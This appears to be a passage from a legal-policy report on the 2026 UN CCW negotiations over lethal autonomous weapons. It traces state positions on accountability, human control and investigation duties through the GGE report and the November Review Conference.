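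Manufacturers have no specific duties either. Box III requires that design and development take the prohibitions and measures into account, and the duty to suppress violations could extend to companies within a state's jurisdiction. Neither provision would have much effect in this case. A company that built a recogniser that cannot detect a red cross, and disclosed this, has probably violated no rule of international law.

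The text also does not address the mental element of crimes, the intent or knowledge that a prosecutor must prove, so it leaves the existing rules unchanged. The negotiators could have stated that recklessness is enough, or that deliberately avoiding knowledge of a system's limits counts as knowing them. Either would have changed the position of a commander who never asked about the system's test results.

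### The March 2026 session

The GGE met from 2 to 6 March 2026 and spent the first three days going through the whole text, reaching Box V on 4 March. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines and emphasised that chains of command "will and must always be human". It also welcomed the measures in paragraph 3, arguing that users need a working understanding of a system to have meaningful control of it, and that meaningful accountability requires such control. The campaign mainly asked states to keep the provisions on control and base a treaty on them. It did not ask for reparation, outside investigators or a lower standard of criminal intent.

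In *Box IV* (2026), a separate statement that day, Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to the measures on testing, training and legal review. Observers had similarly complained in January that the text presented these measures as recommendations when they should be obligations. Additional Protocol I already requires its parties to conduct legal reviews, so the word "should" understates their legal duty.

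The sharpest dispute of the week was over human control, which belongs to Box III but also affects Box V. According to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), the United States refused to accept the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations rejected the phrase as too weak to protect civilians or uphold international law.

The commander in the ambulance case could have met the American standard by acting in good faith and with all the care that the training allowed. A standard of control would cover ability as well as conduct, including whether the commander could anticipate the system's effects and stop it in time. The American wording matches the ordinary legal principle that people should not be punished for what they could not have known. But a state could keep meeting that standard while deploying systems that nobody in the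 field properly understands.

Pakistan objected to the argument that terms absent from existing IHL do not belong in the text. It thought the better test was whether the safeguards could deal with this century's problems. The ICRC likewise argued that the elements should go beyond restating existing rules, by clarifying how they apply to autonomous weapons and adding specific measures. Paragraphs 1, 2 and 4 of Box V mostly restate existing rules. The specific measures are in paragraph 3, which is worded only as what states "should" do, and in paragraph 5, which contains a duty to investigate.

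On the last afternoon, Belgium argued for clear rules on behalf of the people who might be blamed. Its delegate said that commanders wanted predictable and controllable systems because "they will be held accountable if something goes wrong", according to the United Nations transcript for 6 March. The delegate added that developers and manufacturers would also be held accountable, based on the due diligence expected of private companies. This is plausible as a forecast of domestic lawsuits, but the December text sets no due diligence standard for companies, so any such liability would have to come from other law.

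### Support for negotiations and the June version

On 5 September 2025, the last day of that year's second session, Brazil delivered a joint statement for 42 states, saying they were prepared to "move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW" on the basis of the Chair's draft, as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The statement still had a little over 40 supporters when the March 2026 session opened. Varella reported that the number had passed 70 by the end of that week, after a group of African states and others joined.

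These governments supported the text as a starting point, without committing to every line of Box V. Because the CCW decides by consensus, they could not start negotiations by majority vote. But their support made it harder for an objecting state to claim that the group had produced nothing worth negotiating.

Several delegations worried about losing the text they had. Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs one after another in search of consensus. Pakistan's delegate recalled the final night of the 2023 session, when delegations sat until one or two in the morning and "ended up deleting almost everything from the report". To avoid repeating this, Pakistan preferred to put the elements in an annex, as the parties had done with the Guiding Principles. Austria also favoured treating them as a unit. Russia wanted the agreed understandings in the report's conclusions, without subsections.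 The Chair was open to either arrangement and promised to include the next revision of the rolling text in a draft report well before the final session.

He issued that revision on 5 June 2026, and the draft report is dated 7 July (UNODA, 2026). Box V stayed together and became paragraphs 43 to 47. When delegations took up the draft at the final session, it still contained the duty of states to "ensure individual accountability" and the word "internal" in the duty to investigate.

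## The final GGE session and the Review Conference, August to November 2026

When the GGE opened its last session on 31 August 2026, it had 30 hours of meeting time left and still disagreed about the role of people in using LAWS. The Chair had circulated alternative wording for the draft report on 11 August and consulted delegations on it three times that month, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the opening day. His suggestions changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Delegates spent much of 1 September on that phrase and the surrounding paragraphs, 35 to 38, which were outside the accountability section but affected what a person could later be held accountable for.

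### The dispute over human control

Paragraph 35 allowed states to use LAWS only in accordance with applicable international law. Paragraph 36 called for control and human judgement to uphold compliance. People could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of an attack that it would be lawful. Paragraph 37 covered the context of use, and paragraph 38 listed measures such as limiting a weapon's targets, duration and area, and being able to deactivate it.

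Panama said human control was necessary to establish who is legally responsible when operating an autonomous weapon leads to a war crime, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of Tuesday's debate. Sri Lanka's delegate linked control to responsibility through criminal intent, arguing that if control became a purely technical exercise, it would be exceptionally difficult to hold a commander responsible for an algorithm's failure. Sri Lanka therefore wanted the words "human judgement" to come first. However, the order of the words cannot create intent, and a commander who thinks carefully but has been misinformed about a weapon still lacks it. Sri Lanka had a stronger objection to the word "indirectly", which it feared would let states count programming before a mission as control even if nobody supervised the attack.

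The United Kingdom also started from accountability but supported the reversed wording. It saw the four paragraphs as an account of how people remain legally accountable for a system and how measures of control give effect to that accountability. In this view, legal obligations fall on a person, who judges the expected effects of an attack and whose judgement takes effect through limits on the weapon and on how and where it operates. The British delegate called human mechanisms only one part of the controls that may be needed, and warned against concentrating on responsibility at a single point in the life cycle.

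In the ambulance example, this approach has the advantage of covering the training officer's omission as well as the commander's order. But if control is spread over many stages, each person may have too little of it to be blamed. Moyes warned of this in 2019.

Israel objected to the requirement that people "determine" that an attack would be lawful. It argued that IHL does not require a human determination for each use, and that measures taken before use can be enough. It proposed that people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the use complies with IHL. The text would then focus on whether the result is lawful instead of how the decision is made. State responsibility could still apply, because it does not depend on finding the person at fault. Individual accountability would be harder to establish, because there might be no person who had determined that the attack would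 be lawful. Under the Chair's wording, an investigator could ask who had made that determination and what information they had.

Ireland proposed going further than the Chair by requiring people to make the necessary judgements and keep the ability to act on them throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that in air defence, incoming threats may arrive within seconds, and a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in that time. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack, although an autonomous weapon might still abort it by itself.

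Norway answered that the Irish wording did not require constant direct control. If the law calls for a judgement at a particular moment, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon then. Norway also criticised the Chair's draft for suggesting that a determination before activation was always enough. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, so commanders may have to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

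Norway's reading lets us distinguish the air-defence system from the weapon that hunts vehicles along a supply road. The air-defence crew can make its judgement when it sets the sector and switches the system on, and perhaps nothing relevant will change in the few seconds before an interception. On the road, an ambulance convoy might set out an hour after launch. A commander who learned of it would have to reassess the attack, but could act on the new judgement only with a way to recall or redirect the weapon.

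Pakistan objected that a determination made in good faith could become a substitute for control. A state could decide in advance that an attack would comply with IHL and so satisfy the paragraph, whether or not it could constrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the text required only care, a diligent commander would meet the obligation regardless of what the system could do. The same objection applied to the wording the United States had proposed in March. But Pakistan welcomed the US suggestion, made that morning, that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control.

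### The American proposal and the list of measures

The United States named three measures that it considered always necessary under the IHL rules on attacks: using LAWS within a responsible chain of human command and control, assessing the anticipated effects, including expected civilian casualties, and taking steps to limit civilian harm. The United States had previously wanted to move the chain of command to the accountability section, but now accepted it among the measures of control, as the mechanism through which armed forces apply the rules on attacks.

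The American wording was stricter than the Chair's about limiting the effects of LAWS. The Chair had written that those responsible for using the weapons "can" limit their effects. The United States thought this was insufficient, because people have to limit the effects as far as the rules require. The American wording was more lenient about intervention after launch. It called for measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, or to deactivate a weapon that no longer served its military purpose, only "to the extent feasible". The United States noted that feasibility is already part of the duty to take precautions and of the CCW's protocols.

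Accountability depends heavily on when feasibility is judged. If an army buys a weapon without a communications link, recalling it during an attack is not feasible. A commander could cite the missing link, while the official who chose the cheaper model might say that no particular attack was being considered at the time. The American wording did not specify whether the feasibility test also applied to the purchase.

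Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures in paragraph 38 were obligations. The ICRC argued that they were already a minimum and would become meaningless if states could treat them as optional. It pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration, and required only that a user be able to do some of the things listed. Australia, Canada and Israel held that the measures depended on the circumstances. Norway, which had criticised other parts of the Chair's text, liked his introduction to the list because it described the measures as neither mandatory nor optional.

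Belgium pointed out that the draft clause on changes to a weapon's mission allowed a substantial change if a human authorised it, but did not specify which human. The weapon could propose a new mission to an employee of its manufacturer, who could approve it despite having no part in the operation. Belgium wanted to require approval by a person operating the system. China objected to the word "responsible" in "responsible chain of command" as subjective, although it was willing to be flexible. It also considered legal obligations and responsibility to be internal affairs for which there could be no uniform standard.

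Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended putting "human" before both "judgement" and "control" and keeping the measures on accountability. The Chair kept his reversed phrase, and governments that had disliked it, including Norway and Belgium, had joined the consensus by the end of the week.

The parties also had to decide which law to refer to in paragraph 35. Israel wanted to mention only IHL, while Pakistan and Ukraine argued that a wider reference was needed to cover matters such as state responsibility. The United States suggested the rules of international law "applicable in armed conflict", which Australia understood to include state responsibility. The Chair used similar language when he presented the adopted report a week later. Governments can therefore still argue that the law of reparation applies, though the phrase does not mention it.

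### Changes to the accountability section

On Wednesday delegates discussed the accountability section, which was then paragraphs 43 to 47. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed that states keep records such as operational logs so that they could review how a weapon had functioned. The two institutions wanted to add this to the paragraph on investigations, where they thought traceability would be most useful. The United Kingdom preferred to refer only to explainability. It pointed out that "traceable", as a technical term, does not generally mean tracing a weapon back to an accountable person.

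The Chair circulated a revised draft on Thursday morning. He had deleted paragraph 34, which covered manufacture among other things, because some delegations would not accept "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Later paragraphs moved up by one, so the duty to suppress violations became paragraph 45 and the duty to investigate became paragraph 46.

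The Chair had amended both paragraphs to reflect states' differing obligations under IHL, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of his explanation. He had also cut the investigation paragraph to what he considered essential, so that it would not dictate to states or interfere in their internal matters. The December 2025 version had already left each government to investigate itself, but his explanation suggests that some delegations still found it too prescriptive.

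On the afternoon of Friday, 4 September, the Chair suspended the formal meeting, stopped the clock and asked the parties to return at 7:30 pm. Delegates kept negotiating until that night and adopted the report the same day (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). UNODA lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The group's report kept the central principle of Box V. According to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference the following week, the ICRC noted that the report affirmed that accountability for decisions involving autonomous weapons cannot be transferred to a machine. Norway and Spain confirmed that the report still dealt with responsibility and accountability. But Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted that the group had dropped the references to predictability, reliability and traceability. Thursday's draft still contained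 safeguards on reliability, which Armenia welcomed that day.

Two other omissions would affect an investigation. Ireland and France reported that the parties had left out legal reviews of modified systems. If the army had updated its vehicle-recognition software shortly before the attack on the ambulance, the elements would not specifically call for a new review. The rule on human authorisation for material changes to a mission was also deleted, probably near the end, since Türkiye was still referring to human-authorised mission parameters on Friday afternoon. Without that rule, an investigator has less basis for asking who approved a change that the weapon made after launch.

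France listed how to put accountability into practice among the subjects experts still needed to discuss. Mexico would have liked a stronger result on both traceability and accountability. Their comments suggest that the group was more successful at preserving the principle that people must answer for these weapons than at preserving the means of finding out what those people did.

### How states interpreted the report

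Türkiye explained its understanding of the text before the adoption, and the Chair agreed to put the statement on the record. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye read every "must" as reflecting existing obligations, which apply to each state only as far as it has accepted them. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, declined to acknowledge that the wording reflected settled customary law. It did not regard control and human judgement as new legal standards, and it opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

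This reading matters most where governments already disagree about the law. For example, the report could not be used as proof that Türkiye shared Ukraine's view of the customary duty to investigate. Other parties need not accept Türkiye's interpretation, but they adopted the report knowing that at least one government would read its strongest verb this way.

Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. It considered the result well below its expectations but still a solid basis for negotiating a protocol. It believed another mandate for discussion would not resolve the questions left over from the final week. Brazil made a similar case and criticised the weakening of the prohibitions, especially the one on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited.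 One of the stronger arguments available to the families in the ambulance case had rested on that prohibition.

Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions. It considered international law fully applicable to weapons that use AI. It described human control as important for compliance with IHL, but thought each state should decide the specific forms of that control. Russia disagreed with Austria over who should define human control and whether other states could object when a government defined it loosely.

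The United States called the explanation of control and human judgement a critical advance in the group's thinking. It wanted more work on how existing IHL rules apply and on when states should review modified weapons, and thought this would almost certainly need a mandate of several years. The ICRC regretted that the report recalled general principles without turning them into operational guidance, but still considered it a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also considered the report a sufficient basis, but found that it did not fully reflect the group's progress.

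### The Seventh Review Conference

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The GGE had recommended that the parties endorse the elements there, without prejudice to future discussions, and decide by consensus how the group should continue.

The number of states that accepted the elements as a basis for negotiations had passed 70 in March, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) still reported more than 70 on 4 September. During that week's session, Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the African parties, called for negotiations. Ireland said the two statements represented a majority of the CCW's parties.

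Singapore made the most considered case for caution at the preparatory meeting. It acknowledged that many regard a binding instrument as the gold standard, but thought a premature one would have little effect if states with significant LAWS capabilities stayed outside it. In response to the general call for more discussion, Ireland said ten years had been enough. Norway proposed combining negotiations with expert meetings, as the parties had done for explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s. Lawyers and engineers could then work on questions such as traceability while diplomats negotiated the duties that depended on the answers.

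At the Review Conference, Peru sought a binding protocol within two years, while the United States wanted a non-binding result within five. Britain, France and Germany favoured negotiations that left the legal status of the result open. According to a Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a binding ban, but the United States was among those that opposed a mandate to do so. Because the Conference decides by consensus, support from roughly three-quarters of the parties was not enough to adopt the mandate.

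The talks ended in the early hours of 21 November with a two-year mandate. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed it as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of LAWS. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing and the lowest common denominator. The parties had accepted Peru's shorter timetable but not its demand for a binding protocol, so delegates will begin drafting before they have agreed whether the duties to ensure accountability and investigate incidents will be legally binding.
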